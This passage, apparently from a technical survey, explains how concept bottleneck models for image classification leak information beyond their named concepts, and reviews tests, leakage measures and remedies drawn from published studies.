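Yuksekgonul and colleagues report that r rarely changes confident predictions and mostly acts when the bottleneck is wrong. On CIFAR-100, r must have changed at least 16% of the answers to produce the gain in the table. For those images, the concept scores explain an answer that the full model didn't give. Correcting a concept changes f(ĉ) but not r(z), so a large enough residual can cancel the effect of the correction. Yuksekgonul and colleagues warn that r may dominate when the concepts are insufficient.

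### Two vectors for every concept

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues proposed the concept embedding model as a way to add capacity without unnamed units. For each concept i, the network computes two vectors from the image, c⁺ for "present" and c⁻ for "absent". A small scoring function, shared by all concepts, turns the pair into a probability p that the concept is present. The label predictor receives the mixture

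ĉ = p c⁺ + (1 − p) c⁻.

Suppose for one photograph the "striped chest" vectors are c⁺ = (2, 1) and c⁻ = (0, −1), and p is 0.1. The mixture is (0.2, −0.8). If a person confirms the stripes, p becomes 1 and the label predictor receives (2, 1). With 112 concepts and 16 numbers per vector, the label predictor receives 1,792 numbers, while a reader sees only the 112 probabilities.

To prepare the model for corrections, the researchers randomly corrected concepts during training, replacing each concept's p with the true label with probability 0.25. The mixture is then just the correct vector, so the task penalty updates only that vector. Corrections at test time worked better in models trained this way.

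The accuracy gains were largest where concepts were missing. On a CelebA task with 6 concepts and 256 classes, the embedding model was about 5 points more accurate than a network without concept labels. On a synthetic task, it was as much as 45 points more accurate than ordinary bottleneck models.

But the vectors come from the image, and they can carry much more information than their concept. When the researchers looked up the photographs with the most similar "white wings" vectors, they tended to find birds of the same species. They also found that a few wrong corrections did less harm than in an ordinary bottleneck, probably because the wrong vector still held useful information about the task. They count this as robustness to human error, but it is also evidence that the label predictor can get the answer from something other than the concept's value.

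This extra information can lower accuracy when conditions change. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) added noise to test photographs and then corrected every concept. An ordinary bottleneck was as accurate on noisy photographs as on clean ones, because its label predictor received the same corrected values in both cases. The embedding model was still markedly less accurate on the noisy photographs, because its vectors still depended on the noise. The TravelingBirds result may therefore not hold for models with side channels. The researchers' remedy is to split each vector into a fixed part and an image-specific part, and to shrink the image-specific part as the concept prediction becomes less certain, until it reaches zero at a predicted probability of 0.5.

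### How much of the answer goes around the concepts

Measuring how much accuracy rises when the concepts are corrected is a poor test of whether a model depends on them. Zabounidis and colleagues showed this with two more tests. In one, they replaced an image's concept scores with those of another randomly chosen image, and in the other, they put random values in the unnamed units. The table gives accuracy in percent for models trained with and without a penalty on the information that the unnamed units share with the concepts.

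| Dataset and training | Unchanged | True concepts | Another image's concepts | Random unnamed units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, no penalty | 79 | 93 | 75 | 4 |
| CUB, with penalty | 76 | 96 | 19 | 44 |
| CIFAR-100, no penalty | 60 | 72 | 59 | 2 |
| CIFAR-100, with penalty | 60 | 83 | 8 | 11 |

In the first row, correcting the concepts raises accuracy from 79% to 93%. But the model is nearly as accurate when given another bird's concepts as when given those of the bird it is classifying, so it must be getting most of its answer from the unnamed units. The penalty shifts much of this dependence to the concepts but lowers accuracy by three points.

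On CIFAR-100, the penalised model comes close to a sensible split, in which the named concepts identify the category and the unnamed units identify only which of its five classes is right. If the split were exact, giving the model another image's category would cut accuracy to about 5%, because that category would be correct one time in twenty. The observed accuracy is 8%. With random unnamed units, accuracy drops to 11%, the same as a plain bottleneck.

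In *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra reduce this kind of test to one number. They run the model normally, then again in a "bottleneck mode" in which the side channel's value no longer depends on the image. One way to do this is to average the prediction over side-channel values from the training set. The Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of images for which both runs give the same answer:

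SIS = average of 1[y = ȳ],

where y is the normal answer, ȳ is the answer in bottleneck mode, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If 600 of 1,000 answers match, SIS is 0.60. The paper's formula for the margin of error then gives about 4 points either way at 95% confidence (its worked example has 2, which is too narrow).

Some agreement happens by chance. If both modes answered "no" 90% of the time, independently of each other, SIS would be 0.82. SIS also doesn't measure whether the concept scores carry information beyond the named concepts, so a model can have a perfect SIS and still have this leakage.

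Debot and Marra found that the most accurate models from several families, including embedding models, had low scores even on a digit-addition task where the concepts were sufficient. They then penalised the difference between the two modes during training. In a linear model that judged whether a CelebA face was young, this penalty moved the largest weights from unnamed units to concepts such as "gray hair", and accuracy fell only from 84.94% to 84.75%.

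A model may also need its side channel because the label predictor is too simple. Suppose the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. The two concepts fully determine the answer, but no weighted sum of them gets all four cases right. A side channel can supply "first without second" and "second without first", so the linear layer only has to add them. On the digit task, models with simple, readable predictors could be accurate or independent of the side channel, but not both, until Debot and Marra changed how one of these models learned its rules.

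Kalampalikis and colleagues measure importance instead of agreement. They score each channel by averaging how much it reduces the model's loss alone and how much it reduces it when added to the other channel. Suppose the concepts alone reduce the loss by 0.6, the side channel alone by 0.5, and both together by 0.9. The concepts score 0.5, the average of 0.6 and 0.4 (0.9 − 0.5), and the side channel scores 0.4, the average of 0.5 and 0.3 (0.9 − 0.6). The concept share is 0.5/0.9, or 56%. The researchers look for a share above half, and they raise it by randomly switching off the whole side channel during training. On the eight clothing concepts, a model built this way reached 92.4% accuracy, against 57.1% with no side channel.

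Saralajew and colleagues tested embedding models by fitting a new classifier to the probabilities that a reader sees. With class-level labels, the new classifier identified 69.7% of birds and the embedding model itself 76.9%, a gap of 7.2 points. Part of that gap may come from the test method, because an ordinary bottleneck, which has no side channel, showed a gap of 3.6 points. The evidence is much clearer with per-image labels, where the gap was 15.3 points for the embedding model and 1.0 for the ordinary bottleneck.

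Leakage scores can't replace these tests. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), an energy-based bottleneck had a concept-to-task leakage score of 0.002, compared with 0.052 for an ordinary bottleneck. The energy-based model scored lower because it predicted the answer from the image without relying on its concepts.

### Current models against their own networks

Published accuracies often mix the effect of the bottleneck with that of the underlying network. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports 70.8% on CUB for a standard bottleneck built on an Inception network and 68.3% for the same design on ResNet-18. This 2.5-point gap is larger than the improvement of some new methods over old ones. Tapli and colleagues list their own model at 92.5% on CIFAR-100 and the label-free model at 65.1%, but their model uses a much newer image network.

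The comparisons below keep the network fixed. The clothing row uses the incomplete list of eight concepts.

| Source | Task and network | No bottleneck | Bottleneck | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tapli and colleagues | ImageNet-100, ResNet-50 | 91.3% | 90.1% | 1.2 |
| Tapli and colleagues | ImageNet-100, Perception Encoder | 96.6% | 96.1% | 0.4 |
| Tapli and colleagues | Places365, ResNet-50 | 47.3% | 35.4% | 11.9 |
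| Kalampalikis and colleagues | CUB, soft concepts | 74.9% | 73.8% | 1.2 |
| Kalampalikis and colleagues | CUB, hard autoregressive concepts | 74.9% | 67.0% | 7.9 |
| Kalampalikis and colleagues | CelebA, smiling | 78.5% | 79.3% | −0.8 |
| Kalampalikis and colleagues | Clothing, hard stochastic concepts | 92.7% | 57.7% | 35.0 |

The ImageNet-100 figures come from the best of four vision-language models. With SAIL, the model used for the Places365 figure, the loss on ResNet-50 was 5.7 points. Tapli and colleagues also trained their bottleneck to imitate the unrestricted classifier's class scores, which recovered about three points on ImageNet-100 and about two on Places365. This adds no side channel, but they say they haven't yet checked whether it causes leakage.

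*AnyBottle* (2026) reports no loss of accuracy on six datasets. It selects concepts from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, and on five of the datasets it needs 16 to 60 times fewer concepts than a linear classifier on the whole dictionary. On the sixth, a skin-lesion task called ISIC-7, it uses half of the active dictionary, and the original network performs poorly.

A small loss in task accuracy needs to be checked against concept accuracy, as the two CUB rows show. The soft bottleneck lost only 1.2 points of task accuracy but predicted 80.9% of the concept labels correctly, while the autoregressive model lost 7.9 points and predicted 94.2% correctly. Much of the soft model's apparent advantage may come from scores that no longer match the concepts they are named after.

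## Testing a concept layer for leakage

A concept score can carry information beyond the concept it is named for without lowering concept accuracy. Suppose a model sorts handwritten digits into odd and even, and its only concept is "is a 4". None of the images shows a 4, so the true value is always "absent" and can't help with the task. But the encoder gives odd digits a score of 0.02 and even digits a score of 0.08. Both scores round to 0, meaning "absent", so concept accuracy is 100%, yet a label predictor with a threshold at 0.05 classifies every digit correctly.

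A linear predictor can do this with a weight of 200 and a bias of −10. Odd digits get a total of 200 × 0.02 − 10 = −6 and even digits get +6, so the predicted probability of "even" is about 0.002 for odd digits and 0.998 for even ones. If a user replaces an even digit's score of 0.08 with the true value of 0, the total drops to −10 and the model now wrongly classifies the digit as odd.

Joint training favors this arrangement. Raising the score on even digits from 0.02 to 0.08 adds about 0.03 to the average concept penalty, but it lets the model separate odd from even, which cuts the task penalty from 0.69, the penalty for guessing, to almost zero. The arrangement lowers the total penalty unless the weight λ on the concept penalty exceeds about 22, and Koh and colleagues chose 0.01 for CUB.

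### How much a score can hold

Leakage also occurs when nothing in training rewards it. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) explain this geometrically in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*. An encoder's score depends on how far an input lies from the boundary between "present" and "absent", so it preserves the input's position perpendicular to that boundary. The researchers generated points in four clusters on a plane, with a concept that separates the upper clusters from the lower ones and gives no information about the answer. The last column below shows the scores if the encoder applies a sigmoid to a point's height.

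| Cluster centre | True concept | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −2) | Absent | 0 | 0.12 |
| (1, −1) | Absent | 1 | 0.27 |
| (1, 1) | Present | 0 | 0.73 |
| (−1, 2) | Present | 1 | 0.88 |

The true concept alone predicts the answer correctly only half the time, but all four clusters have different scores. Lockhart and colleagues predicted each point's answer from the three training points with the closest scores. Accuracy was 85.6% with soft scores and 49.5% with rounded ones.

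How much information leaks depends partly on the form of the encoder's output. In a similar two-dimensional task, Mahinpei and colleagues trained an encoder on three concepts before training the label predictor. The true concept labels gave 74.5% accuracy, the encoder's raw outputs 95.9%, and the same kind of outputs after a sigmoid 89.5%. A network that used the input directly reached 99.3%. Because the true concept labels gave only 74.5%, the small gap between 95.9% and 99.3% doesn't show that these concepts nearly determine the answer.

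A hard concept, which is either yes or no, carries at most one bit. Picking one of 200 equally common species takes log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits, so a model with fewer than eight hard concepts must confuse some species. A single continuous score has no such limit. For example, the values 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 0.200 could each identify a different species, even though they all mean "absent". Real encoders are too noisy to use a score this efficiently, but they can leak information about the species without doing so.

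A layer of 112 hard concepts can also carry far more than 7.6 bits. An encoder could set a rare concept to 1 for birds that lack it to signal their species. But each of these false 1s would count as a concept error and lower concept accuracy, whereas the digit model's values of 0.02 and 0.08 do not.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* reports that its yes-or-no concepts don't leak. But that model averages its predictions over random draws of 0s and 1s, so a small leak is still possible. In the digit example, suppose the label predictor gives "even" a probability of 0.47 when the concept is absent and 1 when it is present. A score of 0.02 then gives an average of 0.48, and a score of 0.08 gives 0.51, so the model still classifies the digits correctly. Leaking this way helps little in training, because it lowers the task penalty by only about 0.03, compared with 0.69 for soft scores.

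### One concept at a time

A direct test for leakage is to train a model with a single concept and see whether it predicts better than that concept allows. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) ran this test on the knee x-rays, once for each of the ten findings. For comparison, they also predicted the arthritis grade from the true value of the same finding. The table gives the error (RMSE), averaged over five runs.

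| Source of the concept values | Range over the ten single findings | All ten findings |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential training | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent training | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| True values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

Jointly trained models predicted the grade almost as well with one finding as with ten, and the choice of finding hardly mattered. The true value of the tenth finding predicts the grade with an error of 0.80, but the jointly trained model that used only this finding had an error of 0.44. Most of the information about the grade in the model's score for this finding must have been something other than the finding itself.

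The sequential models had a lower error than the true values for nine of the ten findings, by up to 0.09, and tied on the other, although Margeloiu and colleagues describe both the sequential and independent models as performing about as well as the true values. Part of this difference may arise because a score between two grades of a finding can express real doubt about a borderline x-ray. The rest would be leakage of the kind that Lockhart and colleagues describe, which occurs even when the concept layer is not trained on the task.

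The test exaggerates how much the full ten-concept model leaks. Leakage can improve a one-concept model's predictions more because that model lacks the other nine concepts. Margeloiu and colleagues also kept λ at 1, so with one concept instead of ten, the total concept penalty had only about a tenth of its usual weight. The result is best read as a warning about joint training with a short concept list.

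### Concepts that should be useless

Mahinpei and colleagues ran the digit example as an experiment. They used the concepts "is 4" and "is 5" on images that included neither digit, half of them odd and half even. They trained the encoder first, so parity had no influence on it. Without leakage, the label predictor would have been right 50% of the time, but it reached 69%.

Every concept label in training was "absent", but the scores still varied with the shape of the digit. The "is 4" score correlated at −0.72 with the main direction along which the images differ. Position along that direction alone predicts parity with 86% accuracy.

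Lockhart and colleagues repeated the test with their nearest-neighbour method and got 67.3% accuracy from soft scores and 50.5% from rounded ones. They also ran it with all ten digits present. Two concepts then determine the parity of a fifth of the images, and guessing the rest gives an expected accuracy of 60%. Soft scores gave 64.2% and rounded scores 59.6%. Leakage therefore added about 5 points in the ordinary case, compared with 17 in the extreme one. An encoder probably gives cleaner scores when it has real examples to learn from.

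Another version of this test leaves out a concept that the task needs. Mahinpei and colleagues generated points with three independent coordinates. Each of the three concepts was whether one of the coordinates was positive. The answer was "yes" if at least two coordinates were positive. They then removed the third concept.

Given the true labels of two concepts, the best guess is always right when they agree and right half the time when they disagree. This caps accuracy at 75% and the AUC at 0.875, and a network trained on the true labels reached both figures. A jointly trained bottleneck with the same two concepts had an AUC of 0.999. Each of its two scores predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75, although the three concepts are independent, so the AUC should have been 0.5.

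Adding an unnamed unit did not remove information about the missing third concept from the named units, which still predicted it with an AUC of almost 0.7. The unnamed unit predicted the third concept with an AUC of 0.4 ± 0.4 across runs, so it may have captured the concept in some runs but did not in others. Even with all three concepts in the layer, each unit predicted the other two with an AUC of around 0.65.

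These tests are convincing because the limit on accuracy is known exactly. On a real dataset, a builder can get the same kind of limit by training a flexible classifier on the true labels of a few concepts. If a bottleneck restricted to those concepts is much more accurate than the classifier, its scores must contain information beyond those labels.

### Concepts that mean nothing

In several experiments, including Tapli and colleagues' test with random strings, researchers replaced the concepts with meaningless ones and accuracy hardly changed. This can happen because a set of random scores can preserve nearly all the information in the embedding they come from.

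Suppose an image's embedding is (3, 1), and two "concepts" have the random directions (1, 2) and (2, −1). The scores are 3 + 2 = 5 and 6 − 1 = 5. Someone who knows the directions can solve the two equations to recover (3, 1). A label predictor can use the same information without recovering the embedding. If the best classifier on the original embedding subtracts the second number from the first, the label predictor can get the same result, 2, by computing (3 × second score − first score) / 5.

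Recovering two numbers takes two independent scores, but recovering an embedding of 1,000 numbers can take fewer than 1,000 random concepts. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) explain why in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*. The embeddings of real images tend to lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the embedding has entries. If that surface is flat and has 50 dimensions, 50 random scores normally allow exact recovery. For curved surfaces, they rely on a version of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, a theorem on how many random projections are enough to roughly preserve the distances between points.

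In experiments on CIFAR-100, accuracy rose with the number of random concepts until it approached that of the network without a bottleneck. Models with named concepts, including label-free and post-hoc models, were only slightly more accurate than models with the same number of random concepts.

Mahinpei and colleagues separated the effect of a long concept list from that of soft scores. They used images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7, divided the image space with random planes, and defined each concept as which side of a plane an image lies on. The task was again to predict parity.

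| Number of random concepts | Accuracy, hard | Accuracy, soft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

The results in the hard column use only the information in the concepts' own yes-or-no values, so they aren't leakage in the strict sense. They show that a long list of concepts can be useful even if nobody could describe its entries. Soft scores add another 14 points in the last row.

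Srivastava and colleagues, who developed VLG-CBM, proposed limiting the number of effective concepts, which is the average number of concepts with a nonzero weight per class. With a limit of five, each class score combines only five numbers on average, too few to rebuild a typical embedding. The limit helps, but an untrained random layer still beat the label-free model under the same limit. The five concepts for each class can be selected from the whole layer, and some random directions will happen to be useful for predicting that class. A fair comparison therefore needs a random layer of the same size and with the same limit. If the named layer does no better than the random one, its accuracy is no evidence that the names are right, though they may still be.

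### Keeping the scores and fixing the rule

Another way to test named concepts is to replace the learned label predictor with a fixed rule. Schmalwasser and colleagues did this using computer-generated pictures of objects that differ in shape, colour and texture. The correct rule is known in advance because these concepts define each class, such as "red striped square". They gave the same concept scores to a learned predictor and the fixed rule, then compared the two. Guessing among the 36 classes would be right about 3% of the time.

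| How the encoder learned its concepts | Concept accuracy | Learned predictor | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of picture | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, very different pictures | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP's labels | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3's labels | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO's labels | 85% | 100% | 4% |

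The learned predictor was almost perfect in every row, so its accuracy doesn't show which concepts are sound. The last row also shows that concept accuracy can be misleading. Grounding DINO often failed to detect the concepts in these pictures, and an encoder that mostly answers "absent" can be right 85% of the time when most concepts are absent.

Random labelling errors did little harm because they averaged out in training. The vision-language models' errors were correlated with the network's activations, so the encoder learned them as if they were part of the concept. The vision-language models were trained mainly on photographs, so geometric shapes on a white background are a hard test for them, and the last three rows are probably a poor guide to how they do on birds.

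A failure under the fixed rule also isn't always caused by leakage. If an encoder's "red" and "blue" scores were swapped, they would contain the right information under the wrong names. A learned predictor would swap them back, but the fixed rule would fail. Schmalwasser and colleagues therefore treat unfaithful concepts and leakage as separate problems, either of which can occur without the other.

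### Keeping the rule and supplying true concepts

The converse test keeps the learned predictor and replaces the scores with true concept values. In the digit model, accuracy then drops from 100% to 50%.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, which appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2026, turns this into an intervention score:

S = A_ref − A_true,

where A_true is the accuracy of the model's own label predictor on true concepts. A_ref is the accuracy of a predictor of the same type that learned from true concepts in the first place. Subtracting from A_ref avoids blaming leakage for a task that this type of predictor couldn't solve anyway. Each pair of rows below compares two models that look the same by the usual measures.

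| Dataset | Model | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular data | Probabilities, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0.00 |
| Tabular data | Logits, λ = 5 | 99.5% | 99.1% | 0.30 |
| Flat shapes | Logits, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0.00 |
| Flat shapes | Logits, λ = 0.5 | 99.2% | 96.5% | 0.14 |
| 3D shapes | Probabilities, λ = 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 0.00 |
| 3D shapes | Probabilities, λ = 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 0.67 |

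On the 3D shapes, both models got every concept and every answer right, but one lost 67 points of accuracy when it received the same concepts as exact 0s and 1s. Although the datasets are synthetic and real ones rarely give such clean pairs, the table is good evidence that leakage can't be detected from accuracy alone.

A similar comparison in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* uses CIFAR-10 with concept labels from CLIP. After 50 concepts were set to their true values in random order, the label-free model's accuracy fell from 86.7% to 77.8%, while a hard bottleneck's accuracy rose from 86.8% to 89.3%. The label-free model uses standardised similarity scores rather than 0s and 1s, so someone has to choose which score means "present". A poor choice could cause some of the fall even without leakage.

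The intervention score can also miss leakage. It is zero for the digit model, since even a predictor without leakage could only guess from a concept that is always absent. The paper concludes that a bad score proves leakage, but a good score doesn't rule it out. It doesn't recommend the test for concept embedding models. Randomly correcting concepts while training these models can teach the encoder to put more information about the answer into whichever of a concept's two vectors matches the true value. Corrections then improve accuracy because they select the vector with more information about the answer. The paper calls this alignment leakage and found it on CUB and one tabular dataset, but not on three other datasets.

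Shuffling avoids the need to choose replacement values. Zabounidis and colleagues gave each image another image's concepts, which shows whether a model uses its concepts at all. A tester can look for leakage in one concept by shuffling its scores only among images with the same true label. If the scores contain only the label, shuffling has no effect. In the digit model, all images have the label "absent", and shuffling their scores cuts accuracy from 100% to 50%. Shuffling also mixes up legitimate uncertainty about the concept, so a small fall in accuracy is expected even from a good encoder.

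### Measuring the excess in bits

These tests measure leakage by its effect on accuracy. Another approach is to measure the information directly. The entropy H(Y) is the average uncertainty about the answer, in bits, and the mutual information I(A; B) is how much knowing A reduces the uncertainty about B. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* uses these quantities to define two forms of leakage.

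In concepts-task leakage, a concept's score reveals more about the answer than its true label does, so I(ĉᵢ; y) exceeds I(cᵢ; y). The score for concept i is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y)).

In interconcept leakage, a concept's score reveals more about other concepts than its true label does. In general terms, I(ĉᵢ; cⱼ) exceeds I(cᵢ; cⱼ). The published score compares two learned scores instead of a learned score and a true label:

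ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ))).

Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the paper averages them over concepts or pairs of concepts. Suppose the digit task includes all ten digits in equal numbers. Parity has an entropy of 1 bit, and knowing whether a digit is a 4 provides 0.11 bits of information about its parity. If the "is a 4" score separates all even digits from all odd ones, it provides the full bit of information about parity, and CTL is 0.89.

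Using ĉⱼ instead of cⱼ in the second formula can change ICL. If blurred photographs push every score towards 0.5, any two scores will share information about blur, and ICL will include that information even though neither score encodes anything about the other concept.

The paper compared both measures with the intervention score, S, on eight datasets, using models with different values of λ. CTL's correlation with S ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 and was statistically significant on all eight datasets. It was 0.72 on CUB and lowest on a skin lesion dataset, where CTL accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in S. ICL's correlation with S ranged from 0.41 to 0.86 and was significant on five datasets.

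The main alternative was the impurity score that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues had applied to concept whitening. Its correlations ranged from −0.06 to 0.82, and the score was well above zero even for hard models, where both new measures were close to zero. CTL systematically outperformed the impurity score, but ICL had a slightly lower correlation than the impurity score on three of the eight datasets, although the paper states that its scores systematically outperform it.

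Because CTL is a difference between two quantities, lost information can cancel out leaked information. If an encoder loses half of a concept's information about the answer and leaks an equal amount, its CTL is zero. CTL also measures each concept separately. Suppose two scores are each either 0.02 or 0.08, and the digit is even exactly when they match. Neither score alone gives any information about parity, and the two are independent of each other, so CTL and ICL are both zero even though the scores together determine the answer.

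Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, use a definition that handles both cases:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c).

This measure is how much information all the scores together add about the answer when all the true concept labels are already known. For the matching scores it is 1 bit. The estimate is the average log loss of a classifier trained on the true labels minus that of a classifier trained on both the true labels and the scores.

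On synthetic data with 30 known levels of leakage, the estimates fell as the true leakage fell in nearly all settings. They were most reliable when the classifiers were boosted decision trees. A few estimates were negative because of noise, although true leakage cannot be negative. The estimates depend on how well the classifiers learn, so a low estimate may only mean that the second classifier failed to find the leaked information.

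Like Debole and colleagues' leakage score, all of these measures also count real detail about a concept that a yes-or-no label omits.

### What makes a model leak

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* then uses its two measures to compare causes of leakage. The most familiar cause is a low λ. Leakage fell as λ rose, but it levelled off above zero. Beyond a λ of about 10, training gave too little weight to the task, and either accuracy fell or leakage rose again. Raising λ therefore can't remove all leakage from soft scores.

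As λ increases, leakage falls to a level that depends on whether the scores are logits or probabilities. With yes-or-no true labels, the two leaked about equally at low λ, but logits leaked more at high λ.

Leakage increased in 14 of 15 comparisons when the concept set was incomplete. For these, the researchers removed enough concepts that a predictor trained on the true values of the rest dropped from almost 100% accuracy to between 66% and 84%. Leakage also increased in seven of nine comparisons when the task needed a nonlinear combination of concepts but the label predictor was linear, and a high λ generally didn't prevent it. This complicates the usual advice to choose a linear predictor because it is easy to read. Even if its weights are readable, the concept scores they multiply may carry extra information that makes up for what the linear layer can't express.

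Leakage scores can't show whether the concept list is too short or the predictor is too simple. A builder can find out before training any encoder by fitting different predictors on the true concepts. If a linear predictor does badly and a flexible one does well, the linear predictor is too simple. If every predictor does badly, the list is too short for the task.

In embedding models, by contrast, raising λ reduced leakage in the probabilities that a reader sees, but the vectors behind them came to hold more information about other concepts. The two measures would therefore improve when computed on the probabilities, even as leakage moved into the vectors, which readers can't see. The paper also notes that embedding models trained on CUB lose almost no accuracy when up to 90% of the concepts are removed, which would be hard to explain if their predictions came from the named concepts.

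### Reading a concept from the right place

A score can be free of leakage and still come from the wrong part of an image. If an encoder recognises a crow by its head and sets "black wings" to 1, the score matches the label and carries no extra information. But the encoder didn't use the wings, so it would give the same score to a crow with white wings. A score based on the wings can still leak if small differences in it indicate the species.

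Margeloiu and colleagues examined this with saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a score. The simplest kind shows how much a slight change to each pixel would change the score. Integrated gradients, their main method, adds up these effects along a path from a neutral baseline image to the photograph. On CUB, the maps for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird, and the maps for "leg colour" missed the legs. The models had predicted the concept correctly for every photograph.

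The independently trained model had the same problem as the joint one, even though the species-prediction loss did not push its concept predictor to favour pixels that reveal the species. Leakage from the task therefore can't be the whole explanation. CUB's class-level labels are a likely cause, as they were when Saralajew and colleagues traced the source of the evidence for body concepts.

Margeloiu and colleagues doubted their own evidence, writing that existing saliency methods may be badly suited to concept bottlenecks. The baseline alone can distort the result. Integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's effect by its difference from the baseline, so with a black baseline, the pixels of a black wing are assigned zero importance even if they determined the score. Margeloiu and colleagues used random noise as the baseline for their wing maps, which avoids that error but makes the maps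 depend on the noise chosen.

They also applied the method to the label predictor, to see which concepts matter most for each answer, and compared the results with those for a predictor that uses true concepts. On CUB, the R² (1 would be perfect agreement) was 0.47 for the sequential model and 0.24 for the joint one. If the method is unreliable, some of that disagreement is noise. Feng and colleagues also found that equally accurate models can rely on different concepts, so a low R² would not prove leakage even if the method were perfect.

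Changing the image gives stronger evidence than mapping which pixels influenced a concept's score, because the result doesn't depend on a method for assigning credit to pixels. Bader and colleagues generated bird images with one attribute swapped to test whether the score changes with the feature it is named after. Such images are harder to make for x-rays, because a specialist has to check that each edit is convincing.

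### A clinical example

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* describes a hypothetical case where leakage could harm a patient. A model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade, a measure of how aggressive the cells look under a microscope. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread to other parts of the body, but the model has no concept for this. In training, it may learn to encode signs of spread in the tumour grade score.

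Suppose two patients both have high-grade tumours, but the score for "high grade" is 0.80 for the one whose cancer hasn't spread and 0.95 for the one whose cancer has. The label predictor recommends treatment for advanced disease when the score is above 0.90. A pathologist who sees the first patient's 0.80 might reasonably confirm that the tumour is high-grade and set the score to 1. The model would then recommend treatment for advanced disease even though this patient's cancer hasn't spread, and nothing in the concept layer would show why.

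A hospital could check for this leakage by comparing the grade scores of patients who have the same true grade but differ in whether the cancer has spread. If the scores differ systematically between the two groups, they contain information about spread. The same comparison works for gender or any other attribute that should not influence the answer, if the test data include it.

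## Reducing leakage, and whether to

A hospital that finds signs of cancer spread in its "high grade" scores can retrain the model so that the scores carry less of this extra information. Alternatively, it can keep the information and try to confine it to units that nobody would mistake for tumour grade. Most researchers have worked on the first approach, but Espinosa Zarlenga argued in 2026 that the second is often better.

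The simplest way to reduce leakage is to pass the label predictor only 0s and 1s instead of scores, and to train it on true concept labels. This usually lowers accuracy. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, traced the drop to a concept list that is too short and an encoder that predicts each concept separately.

### Hard concepts, one after another

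Predicting each concept separately can produce impossible combinations, as with the bird in silhouette. In a hard model, some draws may have both fur and scales, a combination that never appeared in the label predictor's training data. Unlike a hard model, a soft model can learn what two uncertain scores usually mean together.

Havasi and colleagues predict the concepts in a fixed order. The model draws a 0 or 1 for the first concept, then passes that value, along with features of the image, to a small network for the second concept, and so on:

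p(c | x) = p(c₁ | x) × p(c₂ | x, c₁) × … × p(c_k | x, c₁, …, c_{k−1}).

If "fur" comes out as 1, the network for "scales" can return almost 0. The model repeats the sequence 200 times and averages the label predictor's predictions.

The researchers tested this on CUB and on hospital records, where the task is to predict a warning score from 0 to 15 using 22 concepts such as "severe fever". Concept accuracy in this table is the share of cases in which the model got every concept right.

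| Model | Birds, all concepts | Birds, task | Hospital, all concepts | Hospital, task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% | 35.6% | 48.0% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% | 32.1% | 47.9% |
| Hard, predicted separately | 68.0% | 79.5% | 38.7% | 46.6% |
| Hard, one after another | 81.4% | 81.7% | 41.0% | 48.5% |

The soft model with λ = 0.01 almost never predicted all of a bird's concepts correctly, yet it classified the species correctly 82% of the time. The sequential model came within a point of the best soft model on birds and outperformed all the soft models on the hospital records.

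The bird result is probably due in large part to CUB's class-level labels. The sequential model's two scores are almost equal, as expected if it predicts a species early in the sequence and then outputs that species' labels. On the hospital records, concept accuracy rose by only 2.3 points. A comparison in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* also suggests this explanation. Sequential prediction had higher task accuracy than separate hard concepts on CUB (69.2% against 67.3%), but the gain was less than 0.1 points on CIFAR-10, where concept labels differ from image to image.

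Sequential prediction also takes longer to train. On CUB, it took Havasi and colleagues roughly five times as long as a soft model, with 200 passes of about 83 seconds each compared with 60 passes of 53 seconds.

Corrections are also harder, because correcting a concept should affect the concepts before it in the sequence. In the silhouette example, the model might first give "dark body" a probability of 0.5, then give "black wings" a probability of 0.9 in draws with a dark body and 0.1 in draws with a pale one. When a person confirms black wings, the model fixes that value in every draw and weights each draw by the probability it had given to black wings. The half of the draws with a dark body get a weight of 0.9 and the other half get 0.1, so the probability of a dark body rises to 0.9. This works well when the model had given the corrected values a reasonable probability. If it had given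 them a very low probability in most draws, a few of the 200 draws can end up with nearly all the weight, which makes the estimate noisy.

### Room for a code in 112 yes-or-no answers

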